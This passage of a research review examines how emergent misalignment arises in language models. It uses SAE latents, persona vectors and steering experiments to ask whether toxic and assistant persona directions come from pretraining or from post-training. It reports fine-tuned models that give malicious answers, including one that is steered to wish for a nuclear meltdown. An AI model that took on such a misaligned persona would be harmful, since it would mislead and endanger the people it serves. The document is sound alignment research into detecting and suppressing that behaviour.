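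The result on the helpful-only GPT-4o shows that refusal training is not necessary, but it does not show the same for post-training as a whole. That model had learned to comply even with requests for cruel insults, and it gave misaligned answers 7 percent of the time before any narrow fine-tuning. Its post-training could have taught it about badly behaved assistants without refusal training.

### The assistant persona latent

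OpenAI's December 2025 follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, used the same method to study the latents whose activation fell most. Latent #-1 had the largest fall. Adding its direction back at every token brought misalignment below 1 percent in all the misaligned models and kept incoherence below 1 percent. Other latents could also restore good behaviour, but they all made the answers less coherent.

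Latent #-1, which OpenAI calls the "assistant persona" latent, responds in web documents to explanatory and consumer advice written in a tone like ChatGPT's. In conversations, it is most active on the marker that opens an assistant's turn, and no other latent in the dictionary is as active there. Several other latents that restored good behaviour also concern giving advice or answering questions.

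Toxic and sarcastic latents can push a model towards misalignment or away from it. Many of the latents whose activation fell can restore a misaligned model, but removing them from the original model does little to misalign it. OpenAI concludes that the toxic and sarcastic latents drive misalignment, while the others protect against it.

If the dictionary describes latent #-1 correctly, the latent is probably an old direction that the base model used for the voice of a consumer guide and that post-training tied to the start of every assistant reply. The same observations also fit if post-training built a new representation of the assistant and the SAE approximated it with the most similar latent it had, the one for the consumer guide's voice. When OpenAI compared answers written as the assistant with answers written as the user, latent #-1 ranked only ninth among the latents that were more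 active for the assistant. This leaves room for the second explanation, because the SAE may be representing the assistant with several old latents when none of them matches it exactly.

### How a new direction can look old

A made-up example shows how large the error could be. Suppose post-training creates a persona direction n, and the nearest latent in the base model's dictionary has direction d. Both directions have length 1, and their cosine similarity is 0.4. A narrow fine-tune then adds n to the model's activations at strength 1.

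The component along d rises by 0.4, so the SAE's latent for d will probably become more active. Its other latents will capture some of what remains, and the rest will be reconstruction error. If the latent for d responds to villains in web text, a researcher who looks up its top passages will conclude that fine-tuning amplified a villain persona from pretraining.

Steering would not expose the mistake. Adding d at strength 2.5 supplies 2.5 × 0.4 = 1 unit of n, as much as the fine-tune added, so it could well produce the same misaligned answers, and subtracting d would reduce them. The latent would pass every step of the search even though d accounts for only 0.4² = 16 percent of the squared length of n.

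A loose match between the dictionary's direction and the one the fine-tuned model uses seems less likely for the toxic persona than for the assistant persona. The web passages, the jailbreaks and the steered answers all involve the same sort of character, and their content would probably be less consistent if the match were loose. But consistent content is only indirect evidence that two directions are close.

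### The evidence from inside the base model

In an appendix, Wang and colleagues read latent #10 on the base model's activations and found that it activates on text from the questionable speakers. The SAE learned this direction to reconstruct those same activations, so the claim that the direction is present in the base model is well supported. It isn't an arbitrary direction that only becomes useful in the chat model.

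The evidence about the latent's meaning is weaker. The results come from running the base model on pretraining text and the chat model on chat logs, so they do not show whether the latent activates on the same passages in both models. Testing this would require running both models on the pretraining text and on the jailbreaks. In the chat model, the latent could represent the model's own voice and activate on prompts where it is inactive in the base model.

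All the reported steering experiments used post-trained versions of GPT-4o, so they don't show what the direction does to the base model's behaviour. They also don't show which pretraining documents, if any, gave rise to the direction, since a passage can strongly activate a latent after training without having helped to form it.

### Reconstruction error on the chat model

An SAE trained on the base model should reconstruct a fine-tuned model's activations less accurately if the fine-tuned model uses a direction that the SAE's dictionary cannot express. Wang and colleagues justify using a base-model SAE by citing earlier findings that such SAEs transfer well to instruction-tuned models.

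The main early study is *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, by Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024). They trained one SAE on Mistral-7B and another on its chat version, then replaced the chat model's activations at layer 16 with each SAE's reconstruction. On general text, the chat model predicted the next token almost equally well with either one. The base SAE needed more active latents per token, possibly because it had to combine several base-model directions to represent some of the chat model's directions.

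The result held for a small Qwen model but not for the first version of Gemma 2B, whose weights changed unusually much in post-training. *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?* likewise found that transfer depends on the model and on how developers fine-tuned it. Researchers therefore have to check a base-model SAE on each new pair of base and fine-tuned models.

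For GPT-4o, the step from the base model to the chat model is the uncertain one. Wang and colleagues expected standard SAEs to work because a narrow fine-tune is brief and leaves representations mostly unchanged, and they suggested that longer fine-tuning might require crosscoders. But they trained their dictionary on the base model and used it to read models that had also been through GPT-4o's post-training. By their reasoning, a fixed dictionary is most likely to fail across that post-training.

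Chat template markers need particular care because the base model may hardly have seen tokens of this kind. Kissane and colleagues found that SAEs did very badly on a few tokens with unusually large activations, mostly line breaks and the token that starts a text. These made up less than 1 percent of tokens, and the researchers left them out of most of their measurements. On the chat model's answers to instructions, the base SAE did about as well as the chat SAE, but they did not test it separately on the template markers. Latent #-1 is most active on one of these markers, so its reading there depends on whether the SAE works on them.

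A dictionary with good average accuracy can still miss a new persona direction. If that direction makes up 2 percent of the squared length of the activations on 1 percent of tokens, missing it completely lowers overall accuracy by only 0.02 percentage points. Researchers should measure the error on misaligned answers separately and check whether it points in a consistent direction.

Researchers could also replace the fine-tuned model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, leaving out the error, and see whether the misaligned answers persist. If the answers stay coherent but the misalignment disappears, something the dictionary can't represent must contribute to it. If the misalignment persists, the base model's latents are enough to produce it, though a combination of them might be approximating a new direction.

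### An SAE trained on the chat model

A second SAE, trained on the chat model, can contain latents that post-training created. Finding a latent with nearly the same direction as #10 and the same top passages would make it unlikely that the toxic persona latent is a poor approximation of something new. A latent that steers misalignment more strongly than #10 and only partly matches it would be evidence for a new direction.

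Arditi and Chen (2025), in *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models*, trained one SAE of this kind on activations from each of two other models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which are both chat models. Each SAE had 131,072 latents and was trained on 500 million tokens, about 70 percent of them pretraining text and 30 percent chat, with a small amount of misaligned data. Arditi and Chen then fine-tuned both models on bad medical advice and looked for the latents whose directions best matched the average change in activations just before the model's answer.

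The latents they found resemble those in GPT-4o. One in Llama is active on jailbreaks that ask for an evil character, and steering with it made the model express a wish for a nuclear meltdown. One in Qwen responds to fictional villains such as Sauron, and others respond to sarcasm. For each model, they selected ten latents related to misalignment and set them to zero at a single layer. The rate of misaligned answers dropped considerably but not to zero, and the answers stayed coherent. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports that the activations of jailbreak, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play latents also rise in four models fine-tuned on bad data.

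These results make it less likely that the personas in GPT-4o are a by-product of using a base-model dictionary, because a dictionary that could have learned new latents from the chat model also contained villain and sarcasm latents. The results can't show that these latents existed before post-training, though, because Arditi and Chen read them only in chat models. Even the villain latent's response to fiction was observed only in the chat version of Qwen.

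The matches are also weak. In Llama, the ten latents' cosine similarities with the average change in activations range from 0.134 down to 0.079. With this many latents, the best match to a random direction would be around 0.07. If the ten directions were at right angles to each other, they would together account for only about 11 percent of the squared length of the change, and for about 9 percent in Qwen. Much of the rest may have nothing to do with character, since fine-tuning on medical advice also changes subject and style, but it could include new directions. The ten Llama latents also rose in a model fine-tuned on good medical advice, by more than Arditi and Chen expected, so some of their rise comes from fine-tuning in general.

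Two SAEs trained separately are hard to compare latent by latent. Bricken and colleagues avoid this problem in stage-wise diffing by continuing to train a single dictionary and looking for the latents that change most. Wang and colleagues describe their method as similar, except that they keep the SAE fixed.

For latent #10, researchers would measure how far its direction turns when the dictionary's training continues on the chat model's activations. If the chat model uses the old direction, the latent's direction should turn very little. In the made-up example, d would turn towards n. A latent may also turn because the training text is new, and the stage that pairs the base model with the new text controls for this.

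The extra training can require little data. Kissane and colleagues continued training their Mistral base SAE on 5 million tokens from the chat model, and the result was about as good as an SAE trained from scratch on 800 million. They left the comparison of individual latents to future work.

### Repeated random seeds

The toxic persona and assistant persona latents both come from a single SAE. If another training run on the same activations produced a different set of latents, some details of these findings would reflect the dictionary rather than GPT-4o. Paulo and Belrose measured how often separate runs produce different latents. They found that two runs agree less when the dictionary is larger or more latents are active on each token, and agree more after longer training.

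The SAE for GPT-4o has 16 times as many latents as the largest they tested, which suggests poor agreement. But it was trained on 136 billion tokens, 17 times as many as their Pythia SAEs, which should help. It is hard to tell which effect would be larger. Frequency also matters, since the latents that recurred in all nine of their Pythia runs were mostly those that fire most often, and a latent for toxic speakers may fire fairly rarely on ordinary web text.

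Gerasimov and colleagues found that latents that recur across runs carry most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and predict the next token. They also found that latents that don't recur have little effect individually and tend to respond to rare surface patterns, such as particular strings of characters. The toxic persona latent responds to a broad kind of speech and has a strong effect when used for steering, so it looks more like one that would recur. The steering evidence is only suggestive, because steering adds a much larger vector than the latent normally contributes.

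Researchers could train several SAEs on the base model and check whether each contains a latent close to #10 or a small group of latents that span the same subspace. Suppose one SAE had a single toxic persona latent and another had separate latents for cruelty, sexism and violence. That would be no reason to doubt that the base model represents toxic characters, but it would be a mistake to treat the toxic persona as a natural unit and ask when that exact direction formed. Training more SAEs this way would not reveal a new direction in the chat model, since they would all share the limits of base-model training.

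### Persona-model collapse

In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) question what a rise in the toxic persona latent means. In Marks and colleagues' account, narrow fine-tuning makes the model select a darker character from an intact repertoire. Costa and Vicente propose that it also damages the repertoire, so the model becomes worse at keeping characters apart and playing them consistently. The rise in the latent might then reflect a failure to keep the assistant separate from other characters.

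The experiment tested four models, including GPT-4o, before fine-tuning, after fine-tuning on insecure code and after fine-tuning on secure code. Each model played 100 characters, such as a tour guide specialising in Himalayan plants, and answered 30 questions about moral values on a scale from 0 to 5. It answered every question ten times as each character.

The models gave more extreme answers after training on insecure code. GPT-4o chose 0 or 5 for 19 percent of its answers before fine-tuning, 48 percent after training on secure code and 73 percent after training on insecure code. Costa and Vicente also measure stability, defined as the inverse of how much a character's answers to the same question vary. It fell by 75 percent on average after training on insecure code, but it also fell by 60 percent after training on secure code, so most of the loss came from fine-tuning itself.

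The kind of instability did differ. When GPT-4o answered the same question repeatedly as the same character, its answers differed by at least four points in 109 of 3,000 cases after fine-tuning on insecure code, in two cases after secure code, and in none for the original model. A general loss of ability doesn't explain the change well, because none of the four models did detectably worse on a knowledge test, and GPT-4o made no mistakes when looking up numbers in a table using the same answer format.

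Another result counts against the idea that fine-tuning simply selects a toxic character. When an original model plays someone toxic, it gives low ratings to care and fairness. The models trained on insecure code, answering as themselves, mostly rated these and other values highly. If fine-tuning had only replaced the assistant with a toxic character, the ratings should have dropped. But a sarcastic or manipulative character might answer differently from the toxic characters tested.

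Costa and Vicente also looked inside Qwen3-235B. They recorded its activations for 1,000 characters and measured how many directions the differences between characters occupy, using the participation ratio:

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Each λ is the variance along one direction. Two directions with equal variance give a ratio of 2, while variances of 3 and 1 give 16/10 = 1.6. Adding the same vector to every character's activation, such as a uniform shift towards a villain, leaves the ratio unchanged. In the final layer, the ratio was 10.5 percent lower after fine-tuning on insecure code than in the original model. This drop was about 7 percentage points larger than the drop after fine-tuning on secure code.

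This is evidence that the fine-tune did more than shift every character in one direction, but the effect is limited. Averaged over all 94 layers, the difference between insecure and secure code was only about half a percentage point. The SAE used to find the toxic persona was trained on a middle layer, although of a different model. Each kind of code also had only one training run, and both runs badly disrupted Qwen3. Its coherence on open questions fell from 98.8 out of 100 to 51.2 after insecure code and 45.6 after secure code. Incoherence alone can't explain the lower ratio after insecure code, since the secure model was at least as incoherent, but it makes the results from both models harder to interpret.

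Some of OpenAI's results suggest that the assistant character survives emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues reduced misalignment in a model trained on insecure code to 0.1 percent by retraining it on about 120 examples of secure code, and restoring latent #-1 worked without retraining. A badly damaged character would probably take longer to rebuild. But neither experiment tested whether the model could again play other characters consistently, so selection and collapse may both have occurred. Costa and Vicente themselves regard the two as compatible.

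A misaligned model may have selected a darker assistant persona, or it may no longer be able to keep its characters apart. Measuring the toxic persona latent while the model plays harmless characters, such as a tour guide, would help to distinguish these explanations. If the first is right, the latent should rise mainly when the model answers as itself. If the second is right, it should also rise when the model plays the tour guide. The latent could have come from pretraining in either case, because both explanations start with characters the model could already represent before the narrow fine-tune.

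## Moving persona directions between base, chat and fine-tuned models

Wang and colleagues did not report how the toxic persona direction affects the base model's behaviour. Several later studies come closer to that question by taking a persona direction from one checkpoint of a model and adding it to, or removing it from, another. Both checkpoints affect what such an experiment can show about pretraining. Post-training may have created a direction taken from a chat model, but not one taken from a base model.

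Most of these studies compute directions without a dictionary, by averaging a model's activations on text that shows a trait and subtracting the average on text that shows the opposite. According to *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Chen and colleagues developed this method in 2025 for instruction-tuned models, using system prompts that ask for the trait. Their "persona vectors" therefore come from chat models.

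### A subspace from the chat model

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) studied Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a chat model, before any narrow fine-tuning. The model first generated an answer under a neutral system prompt. Nadaf then ran that answer through the model twice, with the speaker described beforehand as dangerously reckless in one pass and carefully cautious in the other. Because the answer's wording is the same in both passes, the difference in activations reflects how the model represents the speaker.

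Nadaf did this for code, medicine, finance and extreme sports. In each domain, the four directions that best captured the differences span a small subspace of the model's 5,120 dimensions. If U and V hold perpendicular unit directions for two such subspaces, k in each, their overlap is

‖UᵀV‖² / k

Here ‖UᵀV‖² is the sum of the squared cosines between the two sets. The overlap is 1 for identical subspaces and averages 4/5,120, or about 0.0008, for random ones. The overlap between domains averaged 0.513, so the model represents a reckless speaker similarly across subjects.

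Nadaf also included harder comparisons than a random subspace. Writing-style subspaces from the same procedure overlapped even more across domains, at 0.801. But the shared persona subspace had an overlap of only 0.182 with the shared style subspace and 0.097 with the shared topic subspace. The persona subspace therefore has a stylistic component, but most of it is not stylistic.

### Removing and injecting the subspace

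Nadaf next fine-tuned the chat model on bad advice while removing the subspace from its activations on every forward pass:

h ← h − UUᵀh

This deletes the part of h that lies in the subspace and leaves the rest unchanged. Ordinary fine-tuning produced misaligned answers 27.7 percent of the time. The rate was 0.0 percent with the subspace removed and 27.5 percent with a random subspace of the same size removed.

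The random control is weaker than it looks because a random subspace of a few dimensions contains well under 1 percent of an activation's squared length, so removing it hardly disturbs the model. The persona subspace may contain far more, and Nadaf did not run a control that removed an equal share. The persona subspace also had an average cosine of 0.565 with the model's assistant direction, so the intervention might have worked by disrupting the assistant in general. Nadaf repeated the experiment with the assistant direction taken out of the subspace, and the rate was still 0.0 percent.

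A bigger problem is that the model no longer learned the narrow behaviour. Its score for giving the kind of bad advice in the training data fell from 0.902 to 0.000. The intervention may have prevented broad misalignment only by preventing the model from learning to give bad advice. Nadaf points out that this score is not an independent measurement, because it comes from the same alignment ratings as the main result. Nadaf also suggests that giving reckless advice on one subject may itself be part of the disposition.

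The injection experiment avoids this problem because it involves no training. Adding the subspace's direction to the original chat model at five increasing strengths made 0.0, 0.3, 5.6, 19.8 and 45.4 percent of answers misaligned, while at least 98 percent stayed coherent. A random vector of the same length had no effect at any of these strengths. This is good evidence for the effect claim in the chat model, but the result is perhaps less surprising because Nadaf derived the subspace from what changes inside the model when a prompt describes the speaker as reckless. Adding the direction therefore resembles giving the model that prompt.

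Nadaf removed the subspace from a misaligned model after fine-tuning to test how much the model relies on it. Misalignment fell by 36 percent (95 percent confidence interval: 17 to 52 percent). The remaining misalignment may depend on other directions, or removal after training may be a weaker intervention.

The subspace was therefore present, and could produce misalignment, before the narrow fine-tune. Nadaf leaves open where it came from, because the source model was already instruction-tuned. All the results come from one model of one size.

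In *Intrinsic Guardrails*, Aneja, Mittal and colleagues report a similar transfer, which is equally limited as evidence about origin. They extracted personality directions from an instruction-tuned model and used them to control misalignment in its harmful fine-tunes. Surprisingly, removing directions such as the "evil" persona vector raised misalignment above 40 percent, and amplifying them brought it below 3 percent. They interpret these directions as guardrails. A direction that separates good from bad conduct might help a model avoid the bad, so removing it would not necessarily have the same effect as steering towards good.

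### A transplant between models that share only pretraining

Drake and Eberstadt's *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona* (2026) bears more directly on pretraining. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B models on insecure code with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. They computed a persona direction from the resulting models by subtracting the average activation on aligned answers from the average on misaligned ones. They then added this direction to another Qwen2.5 model that shared only its pretraining with the source.

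In Nadaf's experiments, every model had been through the same post-training, which could have supplied the persona. Here, anything the two models share because of their training has to come from pretraining. If the direction produces the same kind of behaviour in both, a natural explanation is that both inherited it from pretraining.

The effect was small. Across three fine-tuning runs, the transplanted direction produced misaligned answers 2.83 percent of the time, compared with about 1.1 percent for random directions, or roughly 23 versus 9 out of 800 answers per run. Drake and Eberstadt left out a fourth run because only one of its 251 coherent answers was misaligned, too few to compute a direction.

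In a larger test with 2,000 answers, the rates of misaligned answers were 3.55 percent with the persona direction, 0.90 percent with a random direction and 0.55 percent without steering. A sentiment direction, tested on 800 answers, gave 0.38 percent. The misaligned answers were spread across all eight test questions. The effect is therefore unlikely to come from disturbing the model in general. It is also about as large as the effect of the fine-tune itself, which produced misaligned answers 1.84 percent of the time in the base model and 3.41 percent in the chat model.

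Still, shared coordinates could explain the transplant without a shared persona. Suppose a later layer multiplies the activation h by a matrix W. Adding a direction v changes the result by Wv, because

W(h + v) = Wh + Wv

The change is the same whether or not the recipient's earlier layers ever produce v. Real layers are more complicated, but models that start from the same pretrained weights usually keep similar later layers. A direction that pushes the source model towards malicious words could therefore do the same in the recipient, even if the recipient has no corresponding persona. In the *Delta-Crosscoder* experiments, steering similarly made the original model agree with the planted facts, which it had never learned.

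Measuring the direction in the base model's own activations helps with this objection. Drake and Eberstadt found that a classifier based on the direction had an AUC of about 0.89 in those activations, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUC was between 0.84 and 0.93 across four fine-tuning runs, and classifiers trained on shuffled labels performed at chance. This is evidence that the direction is present in the base model, and some evidence that it has the same meaning there. They claim only that the direction predates post-training, because a modern pretraining corpus may include text written by aligned models.

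Their evidence on whether the direction affects the base model's behaviour is inconsistent. In one place they write that steering a base model along the direction mainly makes it incoherent. Elsewhere they report that, after they recalibrated the steering strength, the base model gave misaligned answers while two instruction-tuned models resisted. The recalibrated result comes from one fine-tuning run, with 400 answers per condition. A base model may represent something it does not readily act on, as with the backtracking direction that Ward and colleagues studied.

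### Fine-tuning the base model itself

Drake and Eberstadt also ran the narrow fine-tunes directly on the base model, skipping post-training. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers. Full fine-tuning updates all the weights.

| Fine-tune of Qwen2.5-32B | Starting from base model | Starting from chat model |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, insecure code | 1.84 | 3.41 |
| Full fine-tuning, insecure code | 0.06 | 0.34 |
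| Full fine-tuning, bad medical advice | 21.25 | 22.12 |
| Full fine-tuning, good medical advice | 0.88 | 1.00 |

Fine-tuning on bad medical advice misaligned the base model almost as much as the chat model, so emergent misalignment in this model does not need post-training. This is stronger evidence than the helpful-only GPT-4o could provide, and it makes it unlikely that the persona depends on refusal training or preference data. The narrow fine-tune could still have created the persona, so this result is most useful together with the classifier, which worked on the base model before any fine-tuning.

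The second row shows that a fine-tune can leave the persona direction unused. Full fine-tuning on insecure code taught the model to write insecure code but not to give misaligned answers to other questions. It also moved the model's activations slightly away from the persona direction. The cosine between that direction and the overall change in activations was −0.10, compared with 0.17 for the smallest LoRA and 0.05 for the largest. Full fine-tuning on secure code moved the activations away by about as much, so this movement comes from the training method, not the insecure code.

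Drake and Eberstadt think that LoRA has too little capacity to learn a separate circuit for insecure code, so it strengthens a persona that already makes such code more likely. They think full fine-tuning has enough capacity to learn the narrow skill directly. As evidence, they measured how the loss on the training examples changes when they move the chat model along the persona direction. Moving towards the persona reduced the loss on insecure code, with a slope of −0.52, while the slope for a random direction was close to zero. But the slope along the persona direction was also −0.37 for secure code, so most of the benefit has nothing to do with security flaws. After full fine-tuning, the slope for insecure code was only about −0.004.

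The result does not hold for every model or dataset. Full fine-tuning on bad medical advice misaligned this model, and full fine-tuning on insecure code misaligned GPT-4o. A narrow fine-tune that produces no broad misalignment is therefore poor evidence that the original model lacked the persona.

Interfering with the direction during training can also backfire. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, steering away from the persona during full fine-tuning on bad medical advice raised misalignment from 24.2 to 49.7 percent, while steering along random directions left it at or below its usual level. Training probably strengthened the persona to offset the steering. Nadaf's method removes the subspace entirely, so training can't offset it in the same way. The increase is evidence that fine-tuning uses the direction, but a failed attempt to suppress a persona is weak evidence about whether the persona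 existed before fine-tuning.

### Convergent misalignment directions

If fine-tunes on different subjects move a model in the same direction, they may all be using a representation already present in the model they started from. *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (Soligo, Turner et al., 2025) found evidence for this. The paper compared a misalignment direction from a version of Qwen2.5-14B fine-tuned on bad medical advice with directions from other misaligned fine-tunes. It concluded that the directions have something in common that is relevant to misalignment, and that they have similar effects on later parts of the model. In a fine-tune with nine very small LoRA adapters, some produced misalignment only in the context of the training data, while others produced it generally.

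Nadaf found that, in the same model family, three fine-tunes on medical advice, financial advice and extreme sports changed activations in very similar ways. The changes had a similarity score of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for random adapters.

Drake and Eberstadt found much less agreement after correcting for the fact that activations vary far more along a few directions than along others. Those few directions can dominate a cosine similarity. Suppose there are only two axes, and activations vary ten times as much along the first as along the second. The directions (10, 1) and (10, −1) then have a cosine similarity of 0.98. Whitening divides each coordinate by its typical variation, which turns them into (1, 1) and (1, −1), with a cosine similarity of 0.

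Whitening lowered the similarity between the directions for financial advice and extreme sports from 0.57 to 0.04. The highest similarity after whitening was 0.27, between code and medicine. Variation between training runs doesn't explain these low figures, since repeated fine-tunes on code gave similarities of 0.75 to 0.84. Drake and Eberstadt conclude that misaligned fine-tunes share part of a subspace rather than one universal direction. In their tests, removing the medical direction from the medically fine-tuned model cut misalignment from 21.4 to 9.8 percent, while removing the code direction did not reduce it.

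The two studies measured different quantities, which may explain much of the gap. Nadaf compared how far each fine-tune shifted the model's activations, and Drake and Eberstadt compared directions that separate misaligned from aligned answers. Nadaf also used the same fine-tuning method for all three models. Until someone applies both measures to the same models, the high similarity is weak evidence for a single misaligned persona.

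*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) rejects the convergence interpretation. It reports that the evilness of a fine-tuned model's answers depends strongly on the question's distance from the training data in the model's representation space. On this view, a model misbehaves on questions that resemble its training examples, without needing a special direction for misalignment. The experiments cover only supervised fine-tuning, whereas Wang and colleagues also produced emergent misalignment with reinforcement learning. The distance effect is also compatible with a persona, because a question that resembles the training data may activate the persona more strongly.

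Even perfect convergence between the fine-tunes would only trace the direction to the model they started from. In seminar slides, Soligo (2025) lists as a limitation of this work that it makes hypotheses about pretraining without doing any pretraining experiments.

### Adding the Assistant Axis to base models

*The Assistant Axis* transfers a direction from chat models to their base models. To compute it, the researchers had each chat model answer 240 questions as itself and as each of 275 characters, such as a ghost, a hermit or an engineer. The direction is the average activation for the ordinary assistant minus the average for the characters the model fully acted out. Steering a chat model away from the assistant made it more likely to give itself a human name and an invented past.

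For the base models, the researchers collected 400 continuations of each opening, such as "My job is to", at each steering strength. The models shifted towards helpful human roles and mentioned religious purposes less often. After "I would describe myself as", both models listed more agreeable traits. Gemma also described itself as less outgoing and less anxious, and Llama as less creative and less curious.

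The experiment partly supports the effect claim, because the effect is related but not identical. The main text describes no random-direction control for these continuations. The direction came from the chat model, so shared coordinates are a possible explanation here too.

A second experiment tests meaning more directly. The researchers ran answers that Gemma's chat version had written in character through the base model and looked for the main directions along which the characters differed. These were nearly identical in the two models, so the base model distinguishes the characters in much the same way when it reads the same text. But a pirate and an analyst also use different words and discuss different things, and any competent language model would represent those differences. Having the model read one answer under two descriptions, as Nadaf does, would remove this confound. This would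 work on a base model because it would only have to read the text.

### From the base model to the chat model

The more informative comparison is to extract a direction from the base model alone, then steer both the base and chat models with it. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* carried out most of this experiment on Olmo 3 7B.

To get a base model to express a trait, the researchers described a character called Alex in the third person and began a sentence about him, such as one in which he finds a neighbour's lost wallet. One description made Alex malicious and another made him kind. A judge model discarded continuations that were incoherent or did not fit the character. The persona vector v is the average activation on the remaining malicious continuations minus the average on the kind ones. The researchers did the same for sycophancy, rudeness and humour, and steered with

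h ← h + cμ v / ‖v‖

Here μ is the typical length of an activation in the steered model, so c is the size of the push relative to that length. For evil, c was 0.5 in the base model and 0.55 in the chat model, so both pushes were large.

The vectors strengthened their traits in the base model, though humour was much harder to produce than the others. Vectors from the base model also worked in the finished chat model in its usual chat format. Post-training changed how strongly they worked. The evil vector had more effect after supervised training on example answers and less after training on preferences between answers. The final reinforcement learning stage made little further difference. This pattern is consistent with post-training strengthening or weakening an existing direction rather than creating a new one.

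General disturbance is an unlikely explanation, because the real vectors had three to ten times the effect of either of two controls. One control used random directions. The other used a vector recomputed from the same continuations after randomly switching which ones were labeled malicious or kind. However, the researchers ran these controls only on base checkpoints, so the transfer to the chat model has no matching control.

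For the evil trait, the paper also varied the form of the text, using descriptions of Alex, plain-text dialogues that stop just before Alex speaks, and short stories. The table shows how much each vector raised the judge's evil score (0 to 100) in the base model. Without steering, the scores were between 1.3 and 1.9.

| Source of the vector | Tested on descriptions | Tested on dialogues | Tested on stories |
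|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions | +11.2 | +21.5 | +6.7 |
| Dialogues | +8.8 | +18.8 | +3.7 |
| Stories | +7.7 | +25.5 | +5.8 |

All three vectors worked across formats, although the effect of the dialogue vector on stories was not statistically significant. The story vector had the largest effect on dialogues, which suggests that the base model can carry a character from fiction into conversation. Marks and colleagues' account would require this if an assistant's malice comes from fictional villains.

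Yet the three vectors point in quite different directions, with cosine similarities below 0.5. Noise in the judge's ratings does not explain this, because vectors from the same format had similarities of at least 0.93 when the researchers switched to another judge model. The base model apparently has several directions that can make a character more evil. If a chat model's persona direction only partly matches one base-model direction, researchers should therefore compare it with others before concluding that it is new.

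For these four traits, the experiment gives good evidence that the direction is present in the base model and has an effect. The direction came from the base model, so an accidental match between a chat-model direction and the base model's coordinates cannot explain its existence. The evidence that it means the same thing in both models is weaker, because the researchers did not compare how active it is in each model on the same text. The experiment also does not show which training data produced the direction, and the finished Olmo 3 base model had already been trained on chat data during mid-training.

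It also lacks a control for style. The description of malicious Alex includes the phrase "quiet malice" and compares his actions to moves on a chessboard, so the vector may partly represent melodramatic writing. One steered continuation describes Alex as a psychopath who enjoys torture and murder, which is more like a character sketch than something a malicious assistant would say. The story format is somewhat reassuring, because the instructions for writing its examples specified plain, matter-of-fact language. A direct control would be to compute a vector from melodramatic and plain descriptions of the same harmless character and check whether it also raises the evil score.

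The traits are also broader than the toxic persona, and none of the vectors was applied to a model with emergent misalignment. Researchers could extract an evil direction from the base model, fine-tune the chat model on bad advice, and measure how far fine-tuning moves activations along that direction. They could then remove the direction from the fine-tuned model and compare the drop in misalignment with the drop from removing a style direction of equal strength. If removing the base model's direction reduced misalignment about as much as removing one taken from the misaligned model, that would suggest the persona came mostly from pretraining.

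## Tracing persona latents to pretraining checkpoints and documents

The evil direction that steers both versions of Olmo 3 7B came from a finished base model, so it could have formed at any point in nearly six trillion tokens of training, and from almost any of that text. Researchers can narrow this down by measuring checkpoints from earlier in the run, or by searching a corpus for documents that activate a latent. To establish cause, they have to change the documents and retrain the model.

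### Character directions at early checkpoints

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* extracted persona vectors from 17 Olmo 3 checkpoints, spaced most closely at the start of pretraining, and steered each checkpoint with the vectors extracted from it. The first usable vectors appeared 0.22 percent of the way through pretraining, after a little over 10 billion tokens. The evil vector's effect levelled off at about the same point, while the humour vector hardly worked even at the end. The method only works if the model can write coherent sentences about a malicious character, so the directions may have formed earlier.

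This date removes much of the difficulty of interpreting a finished base model, because after 10 billion tokens Olmo 3 was nowhere near the mid-training stage that introduces chat data. Web pages that quote chatbots could still have contributed, but ordinary writing about people is a much more plausible source for a direction that forms so quickly.

However, the early direction is only a rough version of the final one, with a cosine similarity of about 0.3 to the vector from the end of pretraining. The early vectors still steered the finished chat model, though vectors from later checkpoints generally did so more strongly. The researchers also had GPT-4o label the kinds of evil in the model's continuations and found that sadism became more common early in pretraining.

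Results were mixed for Apertus 8B, a multilingual model trained on different data. Persona vectors already worked at its earliest public checkpoint, 1.4 percent of the way through pretraining. Vectors from the base model generally had more effect on the finished chat model in Apertus than in Olmo 3. For evil, however, vectors from checkpoints before 13 trillion tokens had almost no effect on the chat model, although early vectors for rudeness and sycophancy mostly worked. The evil direction that Apertus uses as an assistant may have formed late, or post-training may have changed how later layers respond to the earlier direction.

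The paper claims to have shown directly that persona representations originate in pretraining. It gives strong evidence that Olmo 3 had usable directions for these broad traits early on, but doesn't identify the text that produced them. It also doesn't show when a narrower latent such as the toxic persona formed, because each vector averages over everything that separates malicious continuations from kind ones.

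### Dating latents with a snapshot crosscoder

A crosscoder can follow individual latents through pretraining. Instead of a base and a chat model, researchers give it activations from many checkpoints, or snapshots, of one training run:

f = σ(Σ e_s · h_s + t)

ĥ_s = b_s + Σ f d_s

Here s stands for a snapshot, and σ sets weak activations to zero. The first sum runs over snapshots and the second over latents. Each latent has one decoder vector per snapshot. At a snapshot where the concept doesn't exist, a nonzero decoder vector would only add error and increase the sparsity penalty, so training shrinks it. The lengths of these vectors across snapshots show how the latent developed, and the snapshot where they begin to grow is the date it emerged.

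Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, used this method on Pythia models with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They chose 32 of the 154 public snapshots, 20 of them from the first 10,000 of 143,000 training steps. They trained the crosscoders on middle-layer activations from 800 million tokens of general text, with up to 98,304 latents for the small model and 32,768 for the large one.

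Most latents either existed in the randomly initialised model and gradually faded, or began to grow around step 1,000, roughly 2 billion tokens into training, and peaked at various later points. Latents that respond to the preceding token appeared between steps 1,000 and 5,000, while those that detect repeated sequences or a particular context mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000. In a sample of 100 latents, more complex ones tended to peak later, though the correlation was only 0.31.

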